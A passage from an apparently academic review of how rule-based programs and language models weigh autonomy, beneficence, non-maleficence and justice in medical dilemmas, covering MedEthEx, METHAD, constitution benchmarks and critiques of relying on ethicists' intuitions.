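The rare-disease study is exposed to this error because the models had to answer with a single letter, they answered each question only once, and the study reports no test with the options swapped. Eleven models showed the same preference, which suggests that position doesn't fully explain it, but its size is uncertain. VALUEPRISM is less exposed because the models answered in prose. However, Chandak and colleagues apparently fixed the order of the options when they built each case, so a model received the same order all ten times. Its consistency across those ten answers doesn't show that it would give the same advice with the options reversed.

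### What an average priority leaves out

The weight of a principle should arguably depend on the case, and an average can't show whether a model adjusts it sensibly.

The MedEthEx rule illustrates the problem. Of its 18 kinds of refusal, 16 set autonomy against harm, benefit or both. The rule accepts nine of these, all eight fully autonomous refusals and one of doubtful autonomy with little at stake, so autonomy has a win rate of 56 per cent. A program that accepted all eight refusals of doubtful autonomy and only one fully autonomous refusal would have the same win rate, even though it would overrule seven of the eight fully autonomous refusals.

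VALUEPRISM could miss such a difference because its labels don't show how strongly a choice affects a principle. Overriding a settled religious conviction and overriding an irrational fear can both count as -1 for autonomy, and preventing a death counts the same as preventing a rash. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how priorities change with clinical context.

Their own results suggest that context matters a lot. Suppose one option promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, the other does the reverse, and the remaining principles are not involved. Working back from the published percentages, the fitted weights give GPT-5.2 a 22 per cent chance of choosing autonomy, compared with 56 per cent for the pooled physicians. Yet GPT-5.2 gave nearly the same answer every time in 80 per cent of the cases. It must therefore consistently choose autonomy in some cases and beneficence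 in others, rather than varying its answer within each case as the 22 per cent would suggest, and the four weights don't explain which cases go which way.

A model's choice also depends on its estimates of the facts. It might recommend holding the psychiatric patient because it gives little weight to autonomy, or because it assigns a high probability to suicide. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in emergency triage. The researchers first ask a model how likely it is that a patient needs emergency care, then ask in a separate query whether to send the patient to hospital. If missing an emergency is r times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the model should send every patient whose probability of needing emergency care is above 1 / (1 + r). This threshold is 17 per cent when r = 5 and 9 per cent when r = 10. The researchers can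 infer a model's r from the threshold it actually uses.

Yamin and colleagues applied this approach to an earlier finding that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer service, had missed more than half of clear emergencies. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it, was good at telling emergencies from other cases. Much of the failure could therefore come from an unstated priority on avoiding unnecessary visits, although they could not reproduce the service itself. Estimates of how models weigh the four principles would be more convincing if researchers also asked the models for the probabilities of harm and benefit.

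### Steering with a written constitution

If a model's default priorities are unsuitable, a hospital can try to change them with written instructions. *MedConstBench* tests three such texts, called constitutions: the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics, the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health, and a short safety prompt based on "first, do no harm". Ten openly available models answered 400 clinical dilemmas and 400 general ethics questions with each text and without any. Each answer was scored by the nine models that had not written it, from 0 to 2 on each of twelve criteria. To score autonomy, for example, they judged whether the answer respects informed consent, gives the patient enough information to choose, and considers individual values and objections.

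The judges' scores were close to human ones. On 100 answers, their average had a correlation of 0.76 with the scores of three human annotators, compared with 0.59 for a single judge. These are the averages over the ten models for the clinical dilemmas:

| Constitution | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 1.89 | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| American Medical Association | 1.79 | 1.93 | 1.73 | 1.42 |
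| World Health Organization | 1.77 | 1.87 | 1.73 | 1.53 |
| "Do no harm" | 1.80 | 1.88 | 1.58 | 1.33 |

Justice has the lowest scores here and the highest win rates in the rare-disease study. The method explains most of this conflict. The rubric scores what an answer discusses, not which side it takes. An answer about a patient's refusal loses points for justice if it doesn't mention vulnerable groups or fair access, even when neither is relevant. An answer can also score 2 on all four principles, because it never has to give one up for another.

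The constitutions changed the scores only modestly. The World Health Organization's text, which stresses autonomy and equal access, had the largest effect and raised the justice score most. For nine of the ten models, it raised the average score on all four principles, with no apparent losses elsewhere to offset the gain in justice.

The tenth model was Llama-3-8B, which is older and much smaller than most of the others. With the same text, its overall score on the dilemmas fell from 1.57 to 1.25. Its scores on all four principles fell, which looks more like refusals or muddled answers than a change of priorities. The text did not lower its score on the general ethics questions, so a hospital testing only those questions would have missed the problem.

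The "do no harm" prompt raised the score for non-maleficence in only five of the ten models and lowered the score for autonomy in eight. Adding a safety warning to a medical chatbot may therefore add little safety and make the chatbot somewhat less respectful of the patient's choices.

*MedConstBench* proposes choosing a constitution separately for each model. The designer names the principle that matters most, rules out any constitution that lowers the score on another principle by more than 0.1, and picks the remaining one that scores highest on the chosen principle. This method matched the best possible choice for every model, as expected, because the selection used the same scores as the evaluation. More usefully, 30 dilemmas were enough to pick the same constitution as all 400 about nine times out of ten.

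None of these scores measures whether a constitution changed what the models recommended. A model could write more about fairness and still recommend the same patient for the kidney. Two other studies measured choices directly. In *Geometry of Values* (2026), GPT-5-mini preferred justice to autonomy in about 70 per cent of dilemmas. Instructing it to rank the principles in the opposite order usually reversed this preference, though less reliably in Hindi than in the other four languages tested. Two small Llama models chose almost at random and often took the first option.

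Yamin and colleagues told models how many times worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary visit, then inferred from the models' decisions what ratio they had actually used. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the instruction closely over most of the range. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their ratios. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed theirs in the right direction but not as far as instructed, especially when the instructed ratio was extreme. When told to use a ratio of five or ten, GPT-5-mini with reasoning sent roughly 50 per cent more of the true emergencies to hospital, with no increase in unnecessary visits.

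So capable models can follow a stated priority when it is as simple as a number or a ranking. A fixed ranking is too crude for treatment refusals, so a hospital would also have to state a condition. For example, it could tell the chatbot to support a refusal if the patient understands the consequences, but to suggest another conversation if the patient is refusing because of fear or a false belief. The hospital could check whether the chatbot follows this condition by using the same paired refusals that would test a chatbot's explanations, presenting the options in both orders.

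## How the systems turn autonomy, benefit and harm into numbers

Before a program can weigh a patient's autonomy against the benefit of a treatment, somebody has to specify how much of each is at stake. MedEthEx, Pontier and Hoorn's weighted sum and METHAD all use numbers for this, but their definitions of autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence differ slightly. Some of their apparent findings about ethics depend on these definitions. The case of a competent adult who refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs shows the differences clearly.

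### One refusal in three programs

The values for MedEthEx and the weighted sum are published. The METHAD entries are the answers a doctor would probably give to its questions.

| | MedEthEx | Weighted sum | METHAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Options** | Try again / accept | Try again / accept | Give the antibiotic or not |
| **Non-maleficence** | +2 / -2 | 1 / -1 | The drug itself is unlikely to shorten the patient's life or make it worse |
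| **Beneficence** | +2 / -2 | 1 / -1 | A very large gain in life expectancy, almost certain |
| **Autonomy** | -1 / +2 | -0.5 / 1 | An adult, fully capable, who refuses |
| **Patient's attitudes** | No entry | No entry | Preference for a longer or a better life, willingness to take risks |
| **Experts' answer** | Accept | Accept | Do not treat (a number near 0) |

METHAD uses separate values for the size and likelihood of each effect, while the other two programs combine them in one number. MedEthEx's definitions refer to what an action will "likely" do, so a worker whose patient has a 10 per cent chance of dying has to decide whether that counts as severe harm, some harm or none.

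METHAD also differs from MedEthEx in that it evaluates the treatment, not whether to discuss it with the patient again. A number near 0 is therefore compatible with either accepting the refusal or trying again. If METHAD advised against treating a patient who refuses out of irrational fear, it would not contradict MedEthEx, which would only advise the doctor to talk to that patient again.

The patient's reason for refusing determines the autonomy value in MedEthEx. Meier and colleagues describe no question about the reason in METHAD, so a doctor who doubts it can only enter a lower level of capacity. METHAD's questions about attitudes don't help with this patient, who is neither choosing quality of life over length of life nor worried about side effects, so METHAD records the patient's religious belief only as a refusal.

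### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

If a patient refuses an antibiotic and would die of an infection without it, accepting the refusal gets the worst possible non-maleficence score in MedEthEx, because Anderson and colleagues count preventable harm as a violation of the duty. But the infection causes the death, and the health care worker only fails to prevent it. METHAD defines non-maleficence as the duty not to inflict harm, and its questions about that duty cover only the risks of the treatment. A safe antibiotic therefore barely affects the non-maleficence score, and METHAD counts the death under beneficence, as years of life that the drug would have given the patient. METHAD's definition is closer to Beauchamp's, which is avoiding causing harm.

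Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Many think doing harm is worse, even when the outcome is the same. One argument is that people can fully obey a duty not to injure anyone, while a duty to prevent all harm would never leave them free to do anything else. James Rachels argued in 1975 that the distinction has no moral weight of its own. In his example, a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance seems no worse than one who plans to do the same but finds the child already drowning and watches.

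The distinction is especially hard to draw in medicine, because doctors and nurses have taken on a duty to treat. If a nurse forgets to give an antibiotic to a patient who wants it, most people would say that the nurse has harmed the patient. But a valid refusal ends the duty to give the drug. If a patient refuses it and dies, whether the doctor has harmed the patient therefore seems to depend on how autonomous the refusal was, yet MedEthEx scores accepting the refusal at -2 regardless of how autonomous it was. Pontier and Hoorn similarly question whether euthanasia for a patient in hopeless suffering is maleficence at all.

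MedEthEx's broad definition also makes it hard to represent the harms of treatment. Some antibiotics can permanently damage hearing, so persuading a patient to take one may prevent death but cause deafness. The worker can still enter only one number for harm. None of the program's eighteen kinds of refusal involves a treatment with serious harms of its own. Meier and colleagues warn that, without information about such losses, a program would recommend another year of life even if it meant excruciating pain.

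### What the definition does to Ross's ranking

Anderson and colleagues saw their rule as support for Ross's ranking of non-maleficence above beneficence. They explain that ranking by the intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save five, which depends on the difference between doing and allowing harm. If preventable deaths count as violations of non-maleficence, as they do under MedEthEx's definition, refusing to kill violates the duty five times and killing violates it only once. A strong duty of non-maleficence would then favour killing, so it can't explain the intuition. The rule supports only the narrower claim that failing to prevent a harm matters more than failing to provide a benefit.

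Under METHAD's definition, even this claim disappears. None of the treatments in MedEthEx's four training cases does serious harm as described, so non-maleficence would be 0 for both actions every time. The few months of life from chemotherapy would have to count as a large benefit, to keep that case distinct from the one about symptom relief. The learner would then arrive at this rule:

1. autonomy ≥ 3
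2. beneficence ≥ -3 and autonomy ≥ -1
3. beneficence ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ -2

This is the original rule with everything about harm removed. It matches the same four verdicts, and under it the worker should challenge a less than fully autonomous refusal whenever a large benefit is at stake. The ethicist's verdicts therefore support ranking harm over benefit only if failing to prevent harm counts as violating non-maleficence.

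### One death under two duties

MedEthEx and the weighted sum count the antibiotic patient's death twice, once as a harm and once as a lost benefit, just as MedEthEx does with the chemotherapy patient's lost months. In the weighted sum, the effect is easy to calculate. Pontier and Hoorn gave autonomy the highest weight, 1, but the weights of the other two principles add up to 1.26, so a death that counts under both outweighs it. These are the scores for the religious patient without the bonus of 2 for full autonomy:

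| How the death counts | Try again | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| As a harm and a lost benefit | 0.76 | -0.26 |
| As a harm only | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| As a lost benefit only | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The program needs the bonus for this patient only because it counts the death twice, as a harm and as a lost benefit. If it counted every preventable harm only as a lost benefit, and counted the loss of chemotherapy as a large one, the formula would match all six of the experts' verdicts with its published weights and no bonus.

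Counting everything once would not solve the problem, however. The scale stops at 1, so dying of an infection and living with a facial growth would then count as equally bad. Double counting corrects this by accident, because the death lowers two scores and the growth only one. Suppose a designer instead counted the death once but gave it twice the value of the growth. The system would accept the religious refusal only if autonomy had more than 2.67 times the weight of beneficence, and would try again with the patient who has the growth only if autonomy had less than twice the weight. No weights meet both conditions, so the bonus would be necessary after all.

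Coin and Dubljević criticize METHAD for evaluating outcomes twice. For this patient, that criticism applies more to MedEthEx. METHAD counts the death under beneficence and the drug's side effects, which are a different fact, under non-maleficence. Depending on the weights it has learned, it might still count the death again through its question about how the patient's health would develop without treatment.

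### Autonomy as an amount or a threshold

Anderson and colleagues argue that the worker must accept the religious refusal because the decision concerns the patient's own body, which the patient should control. This argument involves no amounts, and a deadlier infection would not weaken it. It suggests that a refusal settles the matter once it passes a threshold of autonomy. Their conditions for full autonomy are also thresholds, since they require "sufficient" understanding and a decision "sufficiently" free of constraints.

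The usual yes-or-no judgement of capacity uses a threshold too. According to Meier and colleagues, it depends on whether the patient can communicate a choice, understand the information, appreciate the consequences and reason about the options. These abilities come in degrees, so the doctor has to decide how much is enough.

MedEthEx has a threshold in its first clause, and Pontier and Hoorn's bonus is also a threshold. METHAD instead treats capacity as an amount that combines with everything else. Meier describes METHAD's early failure to handle competent patients' refusals as a failure to learn the "overruling power" of autonomy, which a threshold provides. Pontier and colleagues go furthest in treating autonomy as an amount, because they multiply its components. A patient who scores 0.9 for each of information, cognitive functioning and reflection has a positive autonomy of only 0.73,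 although most doctors would probably consider that patient fully competent.

The choice matters most for patients with partial capacity. With METHAD's four levels and some invented weights, a refusal could count in three ways:

| Capacity | Threshold only | Amount only | Amount below a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not capable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginally capable | 0 | One third | One third |
| Moderately capable | 0 | Two thirds | Two thirds |
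| Fully capable | Decisive | Full weight, which high stakes can outweigh | Decisive |

A patient with dementia who is marginally capable might refuse a blood test. If autonomy is only a threshold, the refusal has no weight of its own, even if the test is routine. If autonomy is only an amount, the refusal can stop a routine test but not a life-saving operation, which seems right. But the same arithmetic could override the religious patient. The third column avoids both problems.

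A system that uses a threshold still handles two very similar patients differently if they fall on opposite sides of it. In MedEthEx the consequence is minor, because the patient just below the threshold only has to have another conversation. The consequence would be much more serious in METHAD, where the patient might receive treatment they had refused.

Deciding what should lower a patient's autonomy is also difficult. Anderson and colleagues include pain among the internal constraints. Pontier and Hoorn point out that a patient in hopeless suffering would then not be fully autonomous, although countries that permit euthanasia usually require such suffering. Patients who refuse treatment because it would prolong their pain could lose protection in the same way. The word "sufficiently" leaves room to avoid this result, but an ethicist would have to decide how much pain makes a patient less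 than fully autonomous.

### Why justice is missing

None of the three programs scores justice. In a later account of their model, Pontier and colleagues list it as the least important of four goals, but they don't explain how to score an action for it. Anderson and colleagues left justice for later, hoping that bioethicists might agree about it more than people in other fields do.

Meier and colleagues are less hopeful. They distinguish libertarian theories, which emphasise individual freedom; communitarian theories, which emphasise the welfare of the community; egalitarian theories, which emphasise equal access; and utilitarian theories, which aim at the greatest total well-being. Health systems differ along similar lines. Britain's National Health Service allocates resources partly by quality-adjusted life years, which combine how long and how well patients will live, while the United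 States has traditionally left people to protect their own health. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries also published very different guidelines on who should get an intensive-care bed.

Suppose two patients need the only such bed. The first has a 50 per cent chance of gaining 20 years of life, and the second has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 5. The expected gains are 10 years and 4.5, so a utilitarian would choose the first patient. An egalitarian might draw lots. A communitarian might choose the second patient if that patient were the only nurse in a remote town, and a libertarian might give the bed to whoever had paid for insurance that guaranteed one. A designer who wants to score "treat the first patient" for justice has to choose among these theories before entering a number.

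A fair share also depends on other people. If the pharmacy has plenty of the antibiotic, justice has little bearing on the religious patient's case. If only one dose is left and somebody else wants it, accepting the refusal could save a life. METHAD's inputs about the religious patient would be the same in both situations, so Meier and colleagues leave questions of cost and scarcity to the user.

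Rahimzadeh and colleagues call this a missed opportunity. They argue that social, economic and political conditions are inseparable from the other factors in an ethical judgement, and that any algorithm that omits justice is unethical. MedEthEx gives some support to the first claim, because a lack of money is one of the external constraints that make a decision less than fully autonomous. If a patient refuses an important drug because they can't afford it, the rule's advice to the worker is to try again to change the patient's mind. The program therefore treats an unfair situation as a defect in the patient's decision, when the patient's reasoning may be sound and the patient needs help with the cost.

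A justice score alone would not correct this. Asking why the patient is refusing, and referring anyone who mentions money to a social worker, would be more useful. A program that advises on refusals of cheap and plentiful treatments can reasonably leave out justice, so condemning every program that does so goes too far. But such a program shouldn't advise on who gets a scarce treatment.

### Who enters the numbers

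The religious patient's case could turn out very differently depending on whether staff fill in METHAD's form alone or with the patient, because Meier and colleagues include emotional and social well-being in quality of life. A doctor would probably enter a return to good health. The patient might expect to live with guilt and lose the respect of a religious community, and so rate life after the antibiotic as much worse than before. If staff enter the patient's estimate, the antibiotic has less benefit and counts as harmful, so the principles hardly conflict. Patients are usually the best judges of their own quality of life, but using the patient's estimate would count the patient's convictions twice, once as a refusal and once as a bad outcome.

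Coin and Dubljević recommend confirming that people from different cultures agree on the component scores before building those scores into a program, though they give no data on how much METHAD's advice would vary with the user. Pontier and Hoorn report that doctors disagree about what values mean and how to rank them, and that this varies with the task, the carer and the patient.

Pairs of physicians gave Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas the same labels 59 per cent of the time, while the outside ethicists who tested GenEth agreed with its verdicts 85 per cent of the time. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that people may agree more easily on what to do than on how to describe a case in terms of principles. If so, all three programs require their users to make the kind of judgement that people agree on less.

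Disagreement about some values matters much more than about others. Suppose two clinicians describe the same refusal to MedEthEx and differ by one step on a single question. Going through all the neighbouring pairs among the eighteen kinds of refusal shows how often they would get different advice:

| What the clinicians disagree about | Neighbouring pairs | Pairs with different advice |
|---|---|---|
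| Whether the refusal is fully autonomous | 9 | 7 |
| How much harm treatment would prevent | 12 | 2 |
| How much benefit it would bring | 12 | 1 |

Autonomy is also the hardest of the three to check. A hospital can compare doctors' estimates of harm and benefit with what happened to similar patients, but no later event shows whether a refusal was fully autonomous. The hospital could at least measure how often clinicians agree by having two of them interview the same patient and answer the questions about autonomy separately, before either sees the program's advice.

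## Expert judgement as the source of the rules

MedEthEx, GenEth and METHAD all learn from ethicists' verdicts, which no later event can prove wrong. Even if the learning works perfectly, someone can still ask why a nurse or a robot should follow the result.

### The case for trusting ethicists

The Andersons follow Ross, who compared the moral convictions of thoughtful, educated people to the observations on which a natural science rests. Stating this view in 2011, they claimed "an expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters" and doubted that ordinary people are the best judges of ethical dilemmas. *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), by two of their critics, Hooker and Kim, quotes the statement.

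Anderson and Anderson do not want to rely on one expert's opinion. They answer the relativist, who thinks no action is ethically correct, by pointing out that ethicists agree about many particular cases, both on which features matter and on what to do. They would therefore let machines act only where ethicists agree. They expect agreement to be easier to reach on how machines should treat us than on how people should treat each other.

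They give no argument for this last claim, but it is somewhat plausible. A patient may want a nurse to stay after the end of a shift, and the nurse may want to go home. If the nurse is a robot, there is no wish to go home to weigh against the patient's. In the Andersons' own test, the most disputed questions were the ones about a human health worker and a patient. But a robot still faces a dilemma when two patients want it at the same time, and a car that must hit one of two people faces as hard a choice as a human driver would.

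### Predicting experts, explaining them and being right

People who trust a learned rule may believe that it predicts what experts would decide in a new case, that it explains why they would decide that way, or that it is right. Each belief needs its own evidence.

Prediction is the easiest to test, and the Ethical Turing Test measures nothing else.

Explaining the experts' verdicts is harder, because a rule can reproduce them without reflecting the reasons behind them. Suppose ethicists were influenced, without noticing, by how articulate a patient sounded. If articulate patients usually made fully autonomous decisions, the MedEthEx rule would still predict most of the verdicts, but it would misrepresent what produced them. Researchers could test for this influence by describing the same refusal in both fluent and halting words.

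Even a perfect explanation of the experts' verdicts would not show that the verdicts were right. A program trained in 1803 on the verdicts of Thomas Percival and like-minded physicians would have learned that a doctor may hide the truth from a patient if the truth might kill them. It could have predicted the physicians' answers and captured their reasons exactly, but doctors today would still reject its advice. A learned rule is right only if the verdicts are right and the rule extends them correctly. Reflective equilibrium provides some support, because a principle that fits many considered judgements is more credible than one that fits none, but the principle cannot be more trustworthy than the judgements.

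### Hooker and Kim's objections

Hooker and Kim agree with the Andersons that machines should follow principles, and that some of these must protect individuals from being sacrificed for a greater total good. They object to the source of the principles. They argue that an intuition can play a part in ethical reasoning but is not itself an argument. Intuitions also respond to morally irrelevant details of a situation, and professional training does not seem to prevent this.

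They add that relying on intuition defeats one of the purposes of machine ethics. Engineers build self-driving cars largely because human error causes accidents, so it would be odd to build unreliable human judgements into them. This argument goes a little too far, because an ethicist with time to consider a case does not judge under the same conditions as a tired driver. A car that applied the ethicist's verdicts consistently might do better than most people.

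Hooker and Kim's objection about disagreement is stronger. The Andersons would keep machines out of disputed cases, but a machine can't always stay out. A reminder robot that declines to decide whether to notify the overseer has, in effect, decided not to. Hooker and Kim also note that the Andersons hope machine ethics will resolve dilemmas that ethicists have been unable to resolve. A rule learned from cases that ethicists agree on might cover a disputed one, but they would then disagree about whether it gave the right answer.

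Hooker and Kim's last objection concerns the scoring of autonomy. Suppose the media have unjustly accused a manager of fraud. Her company could testify falsely against her and send her to prison, which would satisfy the media and raise the share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one unit of benefit, the violation of her autonomy must score -10,001 to outweigh their gains. If there is only one shareholder, -2 is enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of the manager's autonomy should depend on how many people would benefit from violating it.

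This is a good objection to adding up scores, and it applies fully to Pontier and Hoorn's formula if each person's benefit counts separately. But the MedEthEx rule doesn't add scores. Suppose false testimony scores -2 for autonomy and refusing to give it scores +2. The differential for refusing is 4, so the first clause supports refusing, and no clause supports the false testimony, however many shareholders there are. Their benefit also couldn't reach 10,000, because Anderson and colleagues include the number of people affected in the duty value, which has a maximum of 2.

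The cap has its own drawback. If the false testimony saved 10,000 lives instead of raising a share price, the rule would produce the same answer, and the scores would not reflect the higher stakes. Hooker and Kim are also right that assigning a number to autonomy doesn't explain why a person's decisions should block other people's gains.

### Deriving rules from an agent's reasons

Hooker and Kim take their alternative from the Kantian tradition in ethics. They start from the idea that an action, unlike a reflex, has reasons as well as physical causes. Every action therefore has a conditional form, "if these reasons apply, do this", which is also convenient for programming. They call such a conditional an action plan. The agent must regard the reasons as sufficient together and each one as necessary. Hooker and Kim treat the programmer, not the machine, as the moral agent, who must be able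 to justify the plans that go into the machine.

Since good reasoning doesn't depend on who does it, anyone who thinks certain reasons justify an action must accept that they justify it for everybody. The generalisation test therefore requires that an agent be able to rationally believe that the reasons for the action would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted on them.

For example, a customer steals a watch from an open display case on the action plan "If I would like a new watch and can get away with stealing one, I will steal it." Many other customers would also like a watch and could escape detection. If they all acted on this plan, the shop would put the watches under glass and install security systems. The customer could then no longer get away with the theft, so one of the plan's two reasons would be false, which means the plan fails the test and the theft is wrong.

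In Hooker and Kim's notation, a plan with reasons C and action A passes only if

◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x( C(x) ⇒ A(x) ) )

Here a is the agent, ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that", and P means "it is physically possible that". The brackets describe a world where the reasons apply to the agent, the agent acts on them, and everyone else they apply to does too. The thief can't rationally believe that such a world is possible. The shop's loss isn't part of the test. The theft fails because the thief relies on other people not to do the same.

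Two further principles complete the theory. The first, joint autonomy, forbids plans that interfere with other people's coherent plans. Suppose you intend to cross the street if no cars are coming. I violate your autonomy if I pull you back from an empty street, but not if I pull you out of the path of a car you hadn't noticed, because your plan didn't include crossing in front of one. The second principle requires the agent to choose, among the plans that pass the other tests, one that can rationally be expected to do the most good. Sending the innocent manager to prison interferes with nearly all her plans, so the company must reject it before considering the benefit to shareholders.

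Hooker and Kim then apply the theory to a patient who refuses a drug that would make them slightly more comfortable. The Andersons hold that a reminder system should not notify the overseer, because this would violate the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim looked for the justification in Buchanan and Brock's book and found only expert opinion. They deny that notifying violates autonomy at all, because a preference that the overseer not know is not a plan of action. Since they assume that notifying does some good, their principles imply that the system should notify the overseer.

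If notifying would make the patient lose a privilege, it would interfere with the patient's plan to use it. The system could then notify only if the patient had given informed consent to this arrangement and had realistic alternatives to consenting. This is a useful addition, because none of the Andersons' programs checks what the patient agreed to in advance. The verdict on the simpler case is less attractive, since a patient who turns down a small comfort may reasonably regard it as nobody else's business. Hooker and Kim would answer that this objection is another intuition.

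### What the alternative takes for granted

Hooker and Kim claim to need human judgement only for matters of fact. Some of these facts are hard to establish, such as how a shop or a city would respond if everyone adopted a plan. Hooker and Kim also leave the concept of interference unanalysed and assume that someone can measure utility. Their whole derivation rests on the premise that one's reasons must hold for everybody, which egoists reject.

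The greatest difficulty is deciding what the agent's reasons are. Hooker and Kim discuss an ambulance driver who uses the siren to reach a meeting with the boss on time. If the only reasons in the plan are heavy traffic and being late for the boss, it passes the test, because this happens too rarely for the city to crack down. They reply that the driver would probably do the same when late to collect the children from day care, so the real reason is that it is important to be on time, and this broader plan fails. But a driver who would use the siren only for the boss would still pass, and such a peculiar motive hardly makes using it acceptable. The problem is worse for a machine, which has no motives behind its instructions, because a programmer could write the narrow rule and intend nothing broader.

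The same difficulty affects treatment refusals, which Hooker and Kim don't discuss. One of the MedEthEx patients refuses a drug because of a false rumour that it is unsafe. The patient's plan might be "if the drug is unsafe, I refuse it". Since the drug is safe, giving it by force would not interfere with this plan, just as pulling someone away from an unseen car does not interfere with theirs. If the plan is instead "if I don't want a treatment, I refuse it", force violates the patient's autonomy. Most doctors would insist on the second description, probably because they are already convinced that competent patients may refuse treatment. They would then be using an intuition about the case to choose the premise from which the theory derives its answer.

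### Whether ethicists' judgements are steadier

Hooker and Kim support their doubts about professional intuition with a review of research on ethicists. In a footnote, they admit that the research compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and doesn't test their intuitions directly. According to Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), a defender of philosophers' expertise would have to show that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and that irrelevant factors influence them less.

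Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested this with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. The first programme saves 200 of them, and the second has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Half of the participants read the same options in terms of how many people would die. These are the shares who chose the gamble the first time they saw such a scenario:

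| | "Will be saved" | "Will die" |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

The wording therefore affected philosophers at least as much as the others. One defence is that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the difference rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because experts who know the scenario should also know that the numbers are exact.

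The order of the cases mattered too. Participants rated the trolley case with the switch and a case in which someone pushes or drops a person in front of the trolley. Of the philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent gave both actions the same rating if they saw the switch first, and 56 per cent did so if they saw it second. The change was smaller for the other philosophers, from 42 to 52 per cent, but this difference between the groups could be due to chance. Asking participants to reflect and making them wait 15 seconds before answering did not reduce the effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised, and are still inclined to think that a high enough level of expertise would help, but they found no evidence that it does.

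Horvath and Wiegmann's later study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, is slightly more favourable to ethicists. It tested five kinds of framing. Overall, framing influenced both moral philosophers and laypeople, and the effect on philosophers was somewhat smaller, but not significantly so. In one scenario, a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more with diverting it when the question mentioned the five survivors than when it mentioned the fisherman's death, while moral philosophers showed no significant effect. Horvath and Wiegmann accept that one might be sceptical of this result, because they did not correct for testing several effects at once. They also point out that nobody could have predicted without an experiment which framings philosophers would resist.

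Both teams chose scenarios known to sway people, so the results don't show that ethicists would waver over the religious patient who refuses an antibiotic. But both effects could occur in GenEth. An ethicist enters the cases one at a time, so the verdict on the third may depend on the first two. The ethicist also has to describe an outcome as a harm or as a lost benefit, which resembles the choice between "will die" and "will be saved". A second ethicist could enter the same cases in a different order and with different wording, and any verdicts that changed would be poor training examples.

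Philosophers may still have a different kind of expertise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite an earlier finding that philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. If this is their expertise, programs that record an ethicist's verdict but discard the argument for it lose the more valuable part.

### How far ethicists and committees agree

Two surveys allow a check on the consensus that the Andersons assume. Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024), in *Bioethicists Today*, surveyed 824 American bioethicists, 48 per cent of those they contacted, according to the online summary *Survey*. Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024), in *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, compared these results with those of their own survey of 200 researchers.

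Respondents to the American survey agreed most strongly that doctors may not give life-saving care to an adult who has decision-making capacity and has refused it. In the other survey, 95 per cent agreed that patients should be allowed to refuse beneficial treatment. The verdict in MedEthEx's first training case, the religious refusal, is therefore about as secure as a verdict in medical ethics can be. This consensus doesn't cover the other three cases, where the only question is whether to try again to persuade the patient.

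The experts are divided on other subjects. Fifty-nine per cent of the American bioethicists thought doctors may help patients who ask to end their lives. In Räsänen and colleagues' survey, 75 per cent of theists rejected voluntary euthanasia, compared with 4 per cent of atheists. A rule about euthanasia would depend heavily on which ethicists the designers invited. Pierson and colleagues also found that bioethicists' general moral commitments predict their views on particular issues, so asking about cases may not avoid disagreements about theory.

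They report that bioethicists' views differ from the American public's in important ways, and that the field is much less diverse than the population. Bioethicists are more likely to accept abortion, for example, and less likely to accept paying organ donors. An ethicist's view may be better informed, but a hospital that prefers it to its patients' views should be able to explain what the ethicists know that the patients don't.

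METHAD's verdicts are supposed to reflect what an ethics committee would decide, which assumes that different committees would decide alike. *A multi-facility comparative study of agreement contents on ethical issues* (Shimizu, Higa and colleagues, 2024) compared discussions of the same two simulated cases at 12 experienced Japanese hospitals. The hospitals reached broadly similar conclusions that differed in detail. Many stressed building a relationship with the patient and family, finding out what the patient wanted or would have wanted, and then discussing what to do. They agreed largely on how to proceed, but METHAD needs a number for or against treatment.

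Pedersen, Akre and Førde (2009), in *What is happening during case deliberations in clinical ethics committees*, observed nine Norwegian committees discussing the same written case. The committees' conclusions varied, apparently with their members' interpretations, experience and knowledge, and some committees neglected important aspects of the case. Discussions tended to be more systematic when a committee followed a set procedure and used a blackboard. Designers who want to train a system on committee verdicts would do well to collect them from several committees that work this way, and to keep the disagreements in the data instead of replacing them with one predicted answer.

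### Ethics as imitation

*A Lesson From AI* (Wright, 2022) summarises an objection by Gonzalo Génova, Valentín Moreno Pelayo and M. Rosario González Martín to imitation as a standard for machine ethics. Turing's test sets a machine a clear goal, but ethical problems usually have no agreed solution to program, so researchers turned to learning from people's responses. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment from MIT, visitors from 233 countries and territories chose whom a self-driving car should hit. Génova and colleagues argue that a car programmed with the majority's choices would embody a tyranny of the majority. The answers may reveal cultural habits, but treating those habits as norms requires further argument.

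The Andersons could reply that they ask a few specialists what people ought to do, rather than copying the majority, and that GenEth makes an ethicist reconsider when two verdicts conflict. This answers the complaint about majorities, but the Ethical Turing Test still counts imitating ethicists as success. If a program's answer reflected a consideration that all five ethicists had missed, the better answer would count as an error.

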